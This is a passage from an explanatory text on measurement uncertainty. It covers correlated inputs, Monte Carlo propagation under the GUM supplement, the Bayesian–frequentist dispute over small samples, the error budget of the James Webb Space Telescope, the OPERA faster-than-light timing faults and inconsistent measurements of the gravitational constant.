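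Five sets of readings give only a rough estimate of a correlation. Even if the inputs were independent, one coefficient in twenty would fall beyond ±0.88 by chance, so none of the three is clearly distinguishable from chance. The engineer can avoid using the coefficients by calculating a resistance from each set, which gives 127.67, 127.89, 127.51, 127.71 and 127.88 ohms, and treating these five values like the readings of the alcove. Their mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.071 ohms, which already includes the effect of the correlations because each value combines the readings from one set. JCGM prefers this method here because it follows the way the engineer took the data. It also gives the degrees of freedom, which are 5 − 1 = 4. The Guide has no rule for them when inputs are correlated, but *An extension to GUM methodology* provides one for a common kind of dependence.

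If the engineer had instead taken five voltages, then five currents, then five phases, there would be no reason to pair the first voltage with the first current. The correlation coefficients would be meaningless, and the engineer should set them to zero. JCGM calls measuring the quantities separately like this poor procedure, because the voltage across a component and the current through it are directly related.

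The results are also correlated because they come from the same inputs. The correlation coefficient between resistance and reactance is −0.59. If a colleague received only these two values with their uncertainties, calculated the impedance as √(R² + X²), and treated the values as independent, the uncertainty would come out as 0.26 ohms instead of 0.24. The engineer should therefore report the coefficient too.

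### A first-order uncertainty of zero

Even with the correct covariances, the law of propagation uses a linear approximation of the formula. In the gauge-block budget, this left out about 2 nm of uncertainty. JCGM's Monte Carlo supplement to the Guide gives an example in which the approximation produces an uncertainty of zero.

A laboratory calibrates a microwave power meter by connecting it and a standard meter in turn to the same signal generator. A meter reflects part of the incoming wave and absorbs the rest. Engineers describe the reflection by a complex number with a real part X₁ and an imaginary part X₂. If the standard meter and the generator reflect nothing, the power that the client's meter absorbs falls short of the standard's by the fraction

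D = X₁² + X₂².

Suppose the laboratory's best estimate of each part is zero, with a standard uncertainty of 0.005, and the two parts are independent and normally distributed. JCGM stresses that a meter without reflection is in the centre of the range that interests electrical engineers, not an extreme case.

The sensitivity coefficients, 2x₁ and 2x₂, are both zero. The first-order formula therefore gives D = 0 with a standard uncertainty of zero, as if the laboratory knew the loss perfectly. The graph of the formula is a bowl, and the estimates lie at its lowest point, where the slope is zero. But any error in either part, positive or negative, raises D above zero.

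The correct answer can be derived in a few lines. Because the estimate of X₁ is zero, the mean of X₁² is the variance of X₁, u². The mean of D is therefore 2u² = 0.00005. For a normal distribution, the variance of X₁² is 2u⁴, so D has a variance of 4u⁴ and a standard deviation of 2u², also 0.00005. D has an exponential distribution, so the probability that it exceeds t is exp(−t/2u²). That probability falls to 5 per cent at t = 2u² ln 20 = 0.00015, so the shortest 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.00015. JCGM's simulation with a million trials gives the same mean, standard deviation and interval.

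Including second-order terms corrects the standard uncertainty to 0.00005 but leaves the estimate at zero. A normal distribution around zero then gives an interval from −0.000098 to +0.000098, half of which is impossible because D cannot be negative. The 2026 amendment to the Guide would also move the estimate to 0.00005, but a normal interval around that value would still begin at −0.000048, because a normal distribution is a poor approximation of an exponential one.

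JCGM repeated the calculation for two larger estimates of X₁. All values of D in the table are in millionths.

| Estimate of X₁ | Mean of D: first-order / Monte Carlo | Standard uncertainty: first-order / Monte Carlo | First-order 95% interval | Monte Carlo 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | 100 / 150 | 100 / 112 | −96 to 296 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 | 2,500 / 2,551 | 500 / 502 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

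The missing uncertainty is easy to notice at zero, but at 0.010 an engineer who sees only the first-order standard uncertainty of 100 has no reason to doubt it. JCGM warns that if programmers test their software with a strongly reflecting meter, it will seem to work but then give wrong answers for the good meters that laboratories mostly calibrate.

Correlation also affects the uncertainty here, but the first-order formula does not capture it. With a coefficient of 0.9 between the two parts and both estimates at zero, the standard uncertainty rises from 50 to 67 millionths and the interval extends to 185. The variance of D is 4u⁴(1 + r²), so a coefficient of −0.9 would have the same effect. JCGM acknowledges that engineers sometimes find this correlation hard to quantify and suggests repeating the calculation with several trial values to see how much the result depends on it.

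### Monte Carlo propagation

A Monte Carlo calculation needs no sensitivity coefficients and no assumption about the shape of the result's distribution. In JCGM's version it has six steps:

1. Write down the formula and assign a probability distribution to each input. Correlated inputs need a joint distribution.
2. Choose the number of trials, M.
3. Draw one random value for each input.
4. Put these values into the formula and record the result. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are M results.
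5. Take the mean of the results as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
6. Sort the results by size. For a symmetric 95 per cent interval, cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5 per cent. For the shortest interval, compare all the stretches that contain 95 per cent of the sorted results and take the narrowest.

Correlated normal inputs require only a small change to step 3. The computer draws two independent numbers z₁ and z₂ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the power-meter example, it uses u·z₁ for the first input and u·(r·z₁ + √(1 − r²)·z₂) for the second, so both have standard deviation u and their correlation coefficient is r.

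For a coverage probability p, JCGM recommends that the number of trials M be at least 10,000 times 1/(1 − p), which is 200,000 for a 95 per cent interval. A million trials will often give the length of that interval correctly to one or two significant digits. No fixed number is certain to suffice, so JCGM also describes an adaptive procedure. For a 95 per cent interval, the computer runs batches of 10,000 trials. After each batch from the second onwards, it averages the estimate, the standard uncertainty and the two ends of the interval over all batches so far, and uses the variation between batches to calculate the standard deviation of each average. It stops when twice each of these standard deviations is no larger than a tolerance, which is half a unit in the last digit of the standard uncertainty that the engineer considers meaningful. If each evaluation of the formula takes very long,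 JCGM accepts as few as 50 or 100 trials, provided the engineer uses them only for the mean and standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution for the interval.

The engineer can use the same tolerance to test whether the first-order formula is good enough. The engineer calculates the coverage interval with the formula and by simulation, using a tolerance five times as strict for the simulation, which takes about 25 times as many trials. If the two intervals agree at both ends to within the original tolerance, the engineer may use the formula for this measurement and for sufficiently similar ones. The result holds only for the chosen coverage probability.

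JCGM applies the test to the calibration of a weight in air. Air buoys the weight up slightly, by an amount that depends on the densities of the air and the metal. At the best estimates, the correction for this effect and its sensitivity coefficients are all zero, so the first-order formula leaves it out. That formula gives a standard uncertainty of 0.054 mg, and the simulation gives 0.075 mg, 40 per cent more. Rounded to one digit, the uncertainty is 0.08 mg, so the tolerance is 0.005 mg. The ends of the first-order interval differ from the simulation's by 0.045 and 0.043 mg, so the formula fails the test. With second-order terms, the differences shrink to 0.004 and 0.002 mg, and it passes.

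The power meter with X₁ = 0.050 shows how strict the test is. To one digit, the standard uncertainty is 500 millionths, and the tolerance is 50 millionths. The two methods give almost the same standard uncertainty, but the endpoints of their intervals differ by 70 and 63 millionths. Both differences exceed the tolerance, so the first-order formula fails.

### The dispute over small samples

The first step of the simulation requires a distribution even for an input that the engineer knows only from a handful of readings. Metrologists disagree about what it should be, and as a result the Guide and its supplement prescribe different standard uncertainties for the same data. For the mean of n readings with standard deviation s, the Guide uses s/√n. In the supplement, JCGM uses

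u = √((n − 1)/(n − 3)) · s/√n.

The extra factor is 1.73 for four readings, 1.41 for five and 1.13 for ten. For the five resistance values above, it raises the standard uncertainty from 0.071 to 0.100 ohms. With three readings or fewer, the supplement's formula gives no finite value.

The factor comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability using data. JCGM starts from a distribution meant to contain no information about the quantity or the scatter of the readings. Updating it with the n readings gives a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This has heavier tails than a normal distribution because a few readings may happen to lie closer together than usual, and the heavier tails increase its standard deviation.

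For a single series of readings, both documents give the same 95 per cent interval. The Guide multiplies 0.071 ohms by the t-factor of 2.78 for four degrees of freedom, and the supplement takes the same limits, ±0.20 ohms, directly from the t-distribution. The disagreement over the standard uncertainty matters when somebody uses that uncertainty in a further calculation or simply doubles it.

The two formulas rest on different views of probability. To a frequentist, the resistance is a fixed number and only the errors are random. The standard uncertainty estimates how widely those errors scatter, the degrees of freedom indicate how good that estimate is, and "95 per cent" means that the procedure captures the true value in 95 per cent of all uses. To a Bayesian, the distribution describes what the engineer knows about the resistance. It is already wider because there are few readings, so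 the standard uncertainty is not itself uncertain. The supplement adopts this view and states that a Type B evaluation has no degrees of freedom, so the 2 degrees of freedom that the gauge-block laboratory assigned to its temperature limits would have no meaning under it.

The Guide mixes the frequentist and Bayesian views when it adds the variances of Type A and Type B uncertainties. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a Bayesian primer, calls the 1980 recommendation behind this practice "meaningful only in a Bayesian framework", because a frequentist cannot justify treating a judgement as a variance. *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability* says that the Guide itself bases Type B evaluation on subjective probability. Frequentists can reply that the Guide's coverage factor depends on the Welch-Satterthwaite formula, which comes from their approach.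 According to *An extension to GUM methodology*, a different approach would need a different formula.

The wider value also has a practical advantage, because many users double the standard uncertainty without looking up the degrees of freedom. With five readings from a normal distribution, doubling s/√n gives an interval that contains the true value only 88 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the supplement's value is doubled.

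The practical objection is that the wider value usually overestimates the scatter. Pernot and Berthet (2022), in *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean*, simulated 10,000 samples of four readings for which the correct standard uncertainty was 0.5. They averaged the squares of the estimates and took the square root, which suits a method that adds variances. This gave 0.50 for the Guide's formula and 0.87 for the supplement's. In single samples, however, the Guide's value was too small about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the supplement's. With forty readings, the two formulas differed by less than 3 per cent.

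The two views can even lead to corrections in opposite directions. Suppose the laboratory measures X₁ and X₂ of the power meter with independent errors of standard deviation u. Positive and negative errors don't cancel after squaring, so x₁² + x₂² is too high by 2u² on average, and a frequentist would subtract that amount. The supplement's method adds it, because it treats the true values as spread around the measured ones, which makes the average of the squares higher than the square of the average. This is why the simulated mean for X₁ = 0.010 is 150 millionths instead of 100. The better correction depends on what the laboratory knows about such meters. If their reflections vary far more than 0.005 from one meter to the next, adding is right. If nearly all of them reflect almost nothing, a measured 0.010 is probably mostly error, and subtracting will give a closer value.

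Such knowledge could also help resolve the dispute over small samples, because engineers usually know more about an instrument's scatter than the supplement assumes. One alternative that Pernot and Berthet tested, proposed by the statisticians O'Hagan and Cox, builds prior knowledge of the scatter into the calculation. Its strongest version gives that knowledge the same weight as nine extra readings. With four actual readings, this version's estimate came within 20 per cent of the correct value in 82 per cent of samples, compared with 33 per cent for the Guide's formula and 18 per cent for the supplement's. However, the simulation supplied the correct scatter as prior knowledge, and Pernot and Berthet caution that a badly chosen value might take a lot of data to overcome.

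The gauge-block laboratory did something similar when it estimated its comparator's scatter from 25 earlier comparisons instead of its five new readings. With 24 degrees of freedom, the supplement's factor shrinks to √(24/22) = 1.04, so the choice between the two formulas makes little difference.

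## Setting error limits before a machine is built: the James Webb Space Telescope

Designers of a new machine start with the accuracy it must achieve and work out the accuracy each part needs, a process called error allocation. The gauge-block laboratory worked in the opposite direction, because it already had its equipment and wanted to know how good its result was. The designers divide the permitted error among the parts, hold some back as a reserve, and use drawings and models to predict whether each part will stay within its limit. Once the parts exist, they replace the predictions with measured values and can move some of the allowance from one part to another.

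R. R. Donaldson gave an early account of the practice in a 1980 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report on machine tools. Knowt's *Error Budgets*, a set of study notes that cites the report, says the aim is to balance difficulty, risk and cost between subsystems. Suppose a machine may be off by 150 units and has four parts with independent errors. Because the squares of independent errors add, each part may be off by 75 units, rather than the 37.5 given by dividing the total by four. If one part is especially hard to make, the designer can raise its limit to 90 units by tightening the other three to 69 each.

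The designer also has to know how an error in a part affects the finished product. Frey's *Error budgeting* lists typical sources of error, such as parts that bend under load, expand with heat or have imperfect shapes, and requires the engineer to calculate how far each one displaces the tool or the workpiece. In a measurement budget, sensitivity coefficients similarly give the effect of each input's error on the result.

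Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, use "error budget" in another sense, to mean the amount of failure a service is permitted. A target of 99.9 per cent leaves a budget of 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 of every million requests may fail or, if the target refers to time, the service may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The engineers count failures as they occur, and the counts add directly. A team typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability when the budget runs out, but can risk bigger changes when plenty is left. Such a budget limits the total but doesn't divide it among causes or predict how much each will contribute.

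### From a sharp image to 150 nanometres

NASA and its European and Canadian partners launched the James Webb Space Telescope in December 2021. Its main mirror is 6.6 metres across, too wide for the rocket, so the engineers built it from 18 hexagonal segments and folded it for launch. Motors can move and tilt each segment and adjust its curvature. The telescope observes infrared light and works at about 40 degrees above absolute zero.

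A perfect telescope turns the light wave from a star into part of a sphere that converges on a single point. The wavefront error is how far the real wave departs from that shape. A dent 10 nm deep in a mirror delays the light by 20 nm, because the light crosses the dent on its way in and on its way out. To get a single number, engineers square the departure at every point of the wave, average the squares, and take the square root.

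Astronomers wanted sharp images at a wavelength of 2 micrometres. The measure of sharpness is the Strehl ratio S, the peak brightness of a star's image divided by the peak that a perfect telescope of the same size would produce. Lightsey, Barto and Contreras (2004), in *Optical Performance for the James Webb Space Telescope*, relate it to the wavefront error σ and the wavelength λ by

S = exp[−(2πσ/λ)²].

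The requirement was a ratio above 0.8, which allows a wavefront error of up to 150 nm for the telescope and its near-infrared camera together. A second requirement, for the mid-infrared instrument at 5.6 micrometres, is easier to meet because it allows 420 nm.

### How the engineers divided it

The total is first divided into separate budgets for the telescope, the structure that holds the instruments, and the instruments themselves. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (Rigby, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) gives the telescope's limit as 131 nm. That leaves √(150² − 131²) = 73 nm for everything else, although simple subtraction would leave only 19 nm. Within the telescope's limit, up to 54 nm was for changes over two weeks, which leaves 119 nm for its other errors.

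Lightsey and his co-authors divide the error further by cause. One part would remain even in a telescope built perfectly to the design. Another comes from slight misalignment between the mirrors, and a third from the figure of each mirror (the shape of its surface). Drifts and vibrations have their own branches.

They also divide it according to the width of the ripples in the wave. Operators can correct broad ripples, up to about five across the mirror, by moving the segments in orbit, so for these the budget has to cover only what is left after correction. Fine ripples, such as polishing marks, are permanent. Correction also turns some of the broad error into finer error, because 18 stiff segments cannot exactly reproduce a smooth curve.

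Image motion needs a conversion, since engineers measure it as an angle. They ask how much wavefront error would lower the Strehl ratio by the same amount. For a telescope of diameter D whose pointing trembles by an angle θ (a standard deviation along one axis, in radians), the answer is

σ = (λ/2π) · √ln[1 + ½(πθD/λ)²].

A tremble of 6 milliarcseconds, less than two millionths of a degree, is equivalent to 67 nm. *Visualizing the JWST Optical Budget*, from the documentation for the image simulation program WebbPSF, gives the same value.

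The budget also had to stand in for a test of the whole observatory, because no facility could hold all of it at its operating temperatures. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (McElwain, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023) explains this limit. Engineers tested the telescope and instruments together in one chamber, tested the sunshield and spacecraft elsewhere, and used the results to anchor computer models of the whole observatory. *JWST Verification of Complex Optical Systems* (Barto, 2019) describes a tool that tracked every test and its uncertainty so that the models matched the hardware as built. This kind of verification requires knowing how the errors of the parts combine into the error of the whole. Webb's engineers knew this because the physics of light waves is well understood.

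### When errors add directly

At any point on the wave, the total departure W is the sum of the departures from different causes. For two causes, the average of W² includes the same kind of cross term as in the law of propagation, 2 · average(W₁W₂), but the average is taken over the area of one wave instead of over possible errors. If the two patterns are unrelated, this term is close to zero and the contributions add as squares, even if the engineers know both patterns exactly.

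If the patterns are the same, the contributions add directly. Suppose the secondary mirror is slightly too far away and blurs the focus by 30 nm, and an error in another mirror's curvature blurs it by 40 nm in the same direction. The total is 70 nm, not the 50 nm that adding them as squares would give. If the second error has the opposite sign, the total is only 10 nm. *Optical budgeting for LUVOIR* (Lightsey, Knight and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a proposed successor to Webb, states that predicted errors of the same kind, such as several shifts of one mirror along one axis, add directly in a budget. The uncertainties of those predictions still add as squares if they are random and independent.

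Some engineers use a simpler and more cautious rule. *James Webb Space Telescope Optical Simulation Testbed II* (2014) describes a laboratory model of Webb with a permitted error of 80 nm. The paper treats the optical design error, up to 20 nm, as known and adds it directly to the total, combining only the random contributions as squares. This leaves 60 nm for the random part, compared with 77 nm if all the terms were added as squares. This rule is safe because no combination of error patterns can produce more than the direct sum.

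Operators use Webb's near-infrared camera to measure the telescope's wavefront and then adjust the mirrors. If they assume the camera is perfect when it has its own error, they will introduce the opposite error into the telescope's wavefront. The two errors cancel in the camera, improving its images, but every other instrument now receives the added error. The camera can't reveal this, just as the householder's tape couldn't reveal the error in its own scale, so Webb's budget includes a separate allowance for it.

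### The reserve, and what it can pay for

The LUVOIR budget includes an explicit reserve. In one case, it permits a total error of 38 nm and allocates 30 nm to the telescope, 20 nm to the instrument and 12 nm to the management reserve. The squares of these allocations add up to the square of the total (30² + 20² + 12² = 38²). The reserve therefore takes up only a tenth of the permitted variance, although 12 nm is almost a third of 38 nm. Without the reserve, the limits for the telescope and the instrument could each be about 5 per cent looser.

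The reserve also covers a smaller overrun than its size suggests. If the manager gives all 12 nm to the telescope team, the team's limit rises from 30 to √(30² + 12²) = 32.3 nm, so an overrun of even 10 per cent, to 33 nm, would exceed it. The same reserve would raise the instrument team's limit from 20 to 23.3 nm, a larger increase because that team's share is smaller.

Engineers can next take allowance from a team that has some to spare. One item in the budget can exceed its allowance as long as the total above it stays within its limit. If nobody can spare enough, the engineers have to improve the part or ask the customer to accept lower performance. On Webb, an advisory board that included members of the science team met whenever predictions showed that the telescope might miss a requirement, and assessed how the shortfall would affect astronomers. The project also dropped a formal requirement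 for image quality at 1 micrometre to simplify testing. It expected a telescope that met the 2-micrometre requirement to do well at 1 micrometre anyway.

Webb's engineers built further margin into their predictions. They enlarged the models' results by "model uncertainty factors" and assumed the worst case for each input. For one stability requirement, they assumed that the worst wavefront error, thermal distortion and image motion would occur together, although they knew this was statistically unlikely. They also calculated performance for the end of the planned mission, after more than five years of wear.

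JCGM's Guide rejects "safe" values of this kind for measurements, because margins accumulate and later users cannot remove them. They are easier to justify for Webb, because an overestimate could make parts needlessly expensive, but an underestimate could have spoiled a telescope that nobody can visit for repairs. But such predictions are upper bounds rather than best estimates, so it is harder to judge from the result how good the models were.

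### Limits, predictions and results

The prediction for the total comes from *Optics Performance & Stability*, a guide by the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates Webb. The image-motion prediction comes from Rigby and colleagues, and the predictions for the three drifts come from McElwain and colleagues.

| Quantity | Limit | Prediction | Measured in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wavefront error with the near-infrared camera | 150 nm | under 100 nm | usually 60–80 nm |
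| Image motion, in milliarcseconds | 7 | 6–7 | about 1 |
| Slow drift from the mirror's support structure | – | 17 nm | 17.9 nm |
| Faster drift from soft material around the mirror | – | 9 nm | 4.5 nm |
| Oscillation from heaters switching on and off | – | 3.5 nm | 2.5 nm |

Rigby and colleagues put the total about 30 per cent below the prediction. Part of the difference arises because engineers ​measured the telescope when it was new but had predicted its performance at the end of its mission. McElwain and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two directly. According to WebbPSF's documentation, for instance, thermal drifts in the new telescope were expected to be about a third of those at the end of the mission.

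Lower image motion probably explains more of the difference between the predicted and measured errors. Image motion of 1 milliarcsecond is equivalent to about 11 nm of wavefront error, compared with 67 nm at 6 milliarcseconds. If the predicted total was close to 100 nm, this reduction alone would lower it to √(100² − 67² + 11²) = 75 nm, within the measured range. Two feared sources of vibration, the spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft and a cooler's compressor, had no measurable effect during the first months.

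The drifts are a better test of the models. To measure them, operators kept the telescope at its warmest orientation for four days, turned it to its coldest, and tracked the wavefront for a week. Combined by root sum of squares, the three predicted drifts come to 19.6 nm and the three measured drifts to 18.7 nm, both far below the 54 nm stability limit. McElwain and colleagues describe the predictions as bounds, but the largest measured drift was about 5 per cent above its prediction. This suggests the models were good but the margin on this item was small.

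Operators now check the wavefront about every two days and usually adjust the mirrors once the error exceeds 80 nm. The gap between 80 nm and the 150 nm requirement works much like a guard band, the margin inspectors keep between a limit and the stricter value at which they accept a product. During the early months of science operations, the telescope met the stricter criteria about 84 per cent of the time and the requirement all the time.

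Most of the corrections followed sudden tilts of one or more segments. Engineers first saw these tilts during cold tests in 2017. They attribute them to strain that builds up as the structure cools and is then released, but they do not fully understand the sources. The tilts have become rarer, and engineers correct them by moving the segments back.

Micrometeoroid impacts permanently damage the telescope's mirror segments. Before launch, engineers predicted that impacts would add an average of 16 nm to each segment's wavefront error over six years. In May 2022, a single impact added more than ten times that to one segment. After operators corrected what they could, the telescope's lowest achievable wavefront error had risen from 50 to 59 nm. The fine-ripple error now exceeded its limit in the budget, but the total error remained well below its 150 nm limit.

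McElwain and colleagues estimate that about ten similar impacts could use up the entire 150 nm, which is the number obtained by adding 9 nm for each impact. But errors from damage to different segments combine by adding their squares, so the first impact contributed √(59² − 50²) = 31 nm. By this calculation, it would take about nineteen such impacts to get from 59 to 150 nm if nothing else deteriorated. Nobody could estimate from a single impact how often to expect another. For the second year of observations, the project restricted how often the telescope faces its direction of travel, where the most energetic impacts come from, and expected this to reduce impacts by 30 to 40 per cent.

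## Errors nobody listed: the OPERA neutrino result and the gravitational constant

Webb performed better than its error budget predicted, but a budget can also understate the error. It includes only the sources of error that somebody thought of, and a row that was correct when an engineer evaluated it may no longer be. Physicists have documented such failures in measurements of the speed of a neutrino beam and the strength of gravity.

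### A neutrino beam that seemed faster than light

OPERA was a particle detector in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent it a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Light would cover the 731 km from CERN to the detector in 2.44 milliseconds. Theory predicts that neutrinos of this energy lag behind light by less than one part in 10¹⁹, which is far too little to measure. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (ns) earlier than light would have.

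The team could not measure the flight time of individual neutrinos, because CERN made them by firing protons at a target in pulses of 10,500 ns, and any proton in a pulse might have produced a detected neutrino. The team therefore added together the recorded shapes of the pulses and looked for the time shift at which the total best matched the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. This gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 ns. The team also needed the distance, synchronised clocks at both ends, and the delay in every cable and circuit between a clock and a detector. Those inputs account for the systematic uncertainty, shown here as the team listed it in 2011 and in 2012, after it had found two faults.

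| Source | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the instrument that times the protons | 5.0 ns | 5.0 ns |
| Simulation of the neutrino detector's timing | 3.0 ns | 3.0 ns |
| Response of the neutrino detector | 2.3 ns | 2.3 ns |
| Distribution of the time signal at CERN | 2.0 ns | 2.0 ns |
| Point where a neutrino struck the rock | 2.0 ns | 2.0 ns |
| Synchronisation of the two sites by GPS | 1.7 ns | 1.7 ns |
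| 8.3 km optical fibre at Gran Sasso | 1.0 ns | 3.7 ns |
| Three delays in electronics, each | 1.0 ns | 1.0 ns |
| Distance (20 cm) | 0.67 ns | 0.67 ns |
| Point where the neutrino formed | 0.2 ns | 0.2 ns |
| Root sum of squares | 7.4 ns | 8.2 ns |

Combining the systematic and statistical uncertainties gives a 2011 total of 10.1 ns, which puts the early arrival six standard uncertainties from zero. Normally distributed errors would produce a deviation at least this large in about two of every billion experiments. A revised version of the paper gave an early arrival of 57.8 ns, or 6.2 standard uncertainties from zero. The team wrote that no systematic uncertainty it knew of could explain the effect.

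### The fibre and the clock

The optical fibre carried a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock underground. In July 2006 the team measured its delay as 40,996 ns, with an uncertainty of 1 ns, and in June 2007 a portable caesium clock gave the same value. When the team measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 ns longer. By mid-February 2012, they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light reached the circuit that turned each light pulse into an electrical one, so the electrical pulse rose more slowly and crossed its trigger threshold later. The master clock therefore ran 73 ns late, and every neutrino received a time stamp 73 ns too early. After the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to within 2 ns of its 2006 value.

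The master clock also ticked too fast, by 0.124 parts per million. It resynchronised every 0.6 seconds, and in that time its error grew to as much as 74 ns. This fault made neutrinos seem late, which hid part of the fibre's effect. Correcting the fibre delay alone would have turned an arrival 57.8 ns early into one 15 ns late. With both faults corrected and some smaller changes to the analysis, the neutrinos came 6.5 ns early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic one of about 8 ns, a result compatible with the speed of light.

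No other way of combining the listed components would have exposed the faults. Adding all twelve uncertainties directly, as if every error had the same sign, would have given a total of only 20.9 ns. The fibre's error was 73 times its stated uncertainty, and the budget had no row for the clock's frequency. The budget also drew attention away from the fibre, which accounted for 2 per cent of the systematic variance, and towards the proton timing, which accounted for 46 per cent. The team had sensibly worked on the proton timing and cut its uncertainty from 10 to 5 ns.

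More neutrinos could not have helped either. The team compared data across three years, between the two proton pulses in each cycle, and between neutrinos that struck the detector and those that struck the rock in front of it. The timing of all these events depended on the same fibre and clock. In October and November 2011, CERN produced a special beam with proton bunches only 3 ns long, so that the team could match each of 20 neutrinos to its own bunch. This test ruled out mistakes in fitting the pulse shapes, but it also relied on the faulty time stamps.

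The team found the faults by remeasuring parts of the timing system, including a delay it had considered settled for more than four years. It had good reason to check, because the result contradicted a very well tested theory. Neutrinos from a 1987 supernova, though much lower in energy, had also matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. Most measurements, including a language model's benchmark score, have no such expected value to check against. If the cable had been plugged in slightly better, the two faults could have cancelled, and the team would have published an unremarkable speed with both faults still in place.

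### Sixteen values of the gravitational constant

Physicists have no theory that predicts the gravitational constant G, which gives the strength of the attraction between two masses, so they have to check measurements of it against one another. Most laboratories use a torsion balance, in which small test masses hang from a thin fibre or strip and large source masses nearby pull them sideways. The pull twists the fibre or strip slightly, and experimenters calculate the force from the twist.

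The preprint *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) analyses the sixteen measurements behind the value of the gravitational constant G recommended by CODATA, the committee that publishes standard values of physical constants. The measurements differ by far more than their uncertainties allow. Metrologists often express such disagreement as a Birge ratio.

Suppose three laboratories measure the same gauge block and find it 820, 840 and 890 nm longer than 50 mm, each with an independent standard uncertainty of 10 nm. The mean is 850 nm, and the results lie −3, −1 and +4 standard uncertainties away from it. The squares of these numbers add up to Q = 26. If the stated uncertainties were right, Q for N results would be about N − 1, here 2. The Birge ratio is

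R = √[Q/(N − 1)] = √(26/2) = 3.6.

A ratio near 1 means that the results scatter about as much as the laboratories said they would. In this example, correct uncertainties would give a Q of 26 or more only about twice in a million comparisons. Kumar calculates Q for the sixteen values of G, weighting them by their uncertainties and allowing for their correlations, and gets 196 where 15 would be expected. The Birge ratio is again 3.6. It is still 3.1 without the 2014 value from BIPM, the most deviant laboratory.

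One remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by the Birge ratio. CODATA uses a different rule for G. It multiplies all the uncertainties by the same factor, 3.9, so that every result lies within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. The gauge block would need a factor of only 2, because its worst result is off by four stated uncertainties. Neither method identifies what went wrong, and both assume that every laboratory understated its uncertainty in the same proportion.

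Another approach adds what Thompson and Ellison call dark uncertainty. It assumes that each result contains an additional error from unknown causes, with the same standard deviation τ for all laboratories. The statistician chooses τ so that the results become consistent. For the gauge block, 10² + τ² must equal 1,300 nm², so τ is 35 nm. The total uncertainty per laboratory is 36 nm, the same as with the Birge ratio, because all three laboratories had claimed the same uncertainty.

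The two methods weight laboratories differently when their stated uncertainties differ. Suppose one laboratory states 10 nm and another states 40 nm. Multiplying both by 3.6 gives 36 and 144 nm, so the first still receives sixteen times the weight of the second in a weighted mean. Adding a dark uncertainty of 35 nm in quadrature gives 36 and 53 nm, and the first receives only about twice the weight. A multiplier therefore leaves the relative weights unchanged, while an additive term reduces the advantage of stating a small uncertainty. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) applies several models with dark uncertainty to G. Kumar finds that a common multiplier fits the sixteen values somewhat better than an added constant, but cautions that this does not mean the laboratories' errors are physically proportional to their stated uncertainties.

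Either way, statisticians can estimate the missing uncertainty only after several laboratories have disagreed. Such disagreement can abruptly change CODATA's stated uncertainty for the gravitational constant. According to a talk published by BIPM, it was 128 parts per million in 1986, 1,500 in 1998 and 150 in 2002.

### A second attempt with the same balance

Physicists have found some of the errors behind the scatter, often years later. One method measures how the balance's period of oscillation changes when the source masses move. Physicists using it assumed the fibre was equally stiff at all frequencies, until Kuroda showed in 1995 that damping inside the fibre biases the result. *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback* describes a method that avoids this problem by putting the balance on a turntable whose speed changes so that the fibre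 hardly twists. But *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015) notes that the value this second method gave, published in 2000, needed a slight correction for a small mass at the top of the fibre, which nobody had originally considered.

BIPM tried to guard against such surprises by running one balance in two modes. In the free mode, they let the balance turn and measured the angle. In the servo mode, they held it still with an electrostatic force and calculated the torque from voltages and capacitances. Physics Today's *Another close look at “big G”* (2013) reports that the two results from 2001 agreed but were notably higher than the best earlier value. A second balance, whose result BIPM published in 2013, confirmed the high value.

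In 2016, BIPM's second balance went to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). KEYT, a regional news site, describes the project as an attempt to replicate an old experiment rather than add another value to an inconsistent set. During the work, the NIST team identified a gas pressure effect that had hampered its earlier measurements (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2024, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance*). In April 2026, the team published a value for G of 6.67366 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with a standard uncertainty of 30 parts per million (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026, abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*). That is 281 parts per million below BIPM's value, although NIST used the same balance with some modifications.

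The NIST team ran both modes with copper masses and with sapphire ones. Kumar lists the four results.

| Masses and mode | G, in 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² | Stated standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, servo | 6.673642 | 23 parts per million |
| Copper, free | 6.674021 | 30 parts per million |
| Sapphire, servo | 6.672637 | 38 parts per million |
| Sapphire, free | 6.673636 | 94 parts per million |

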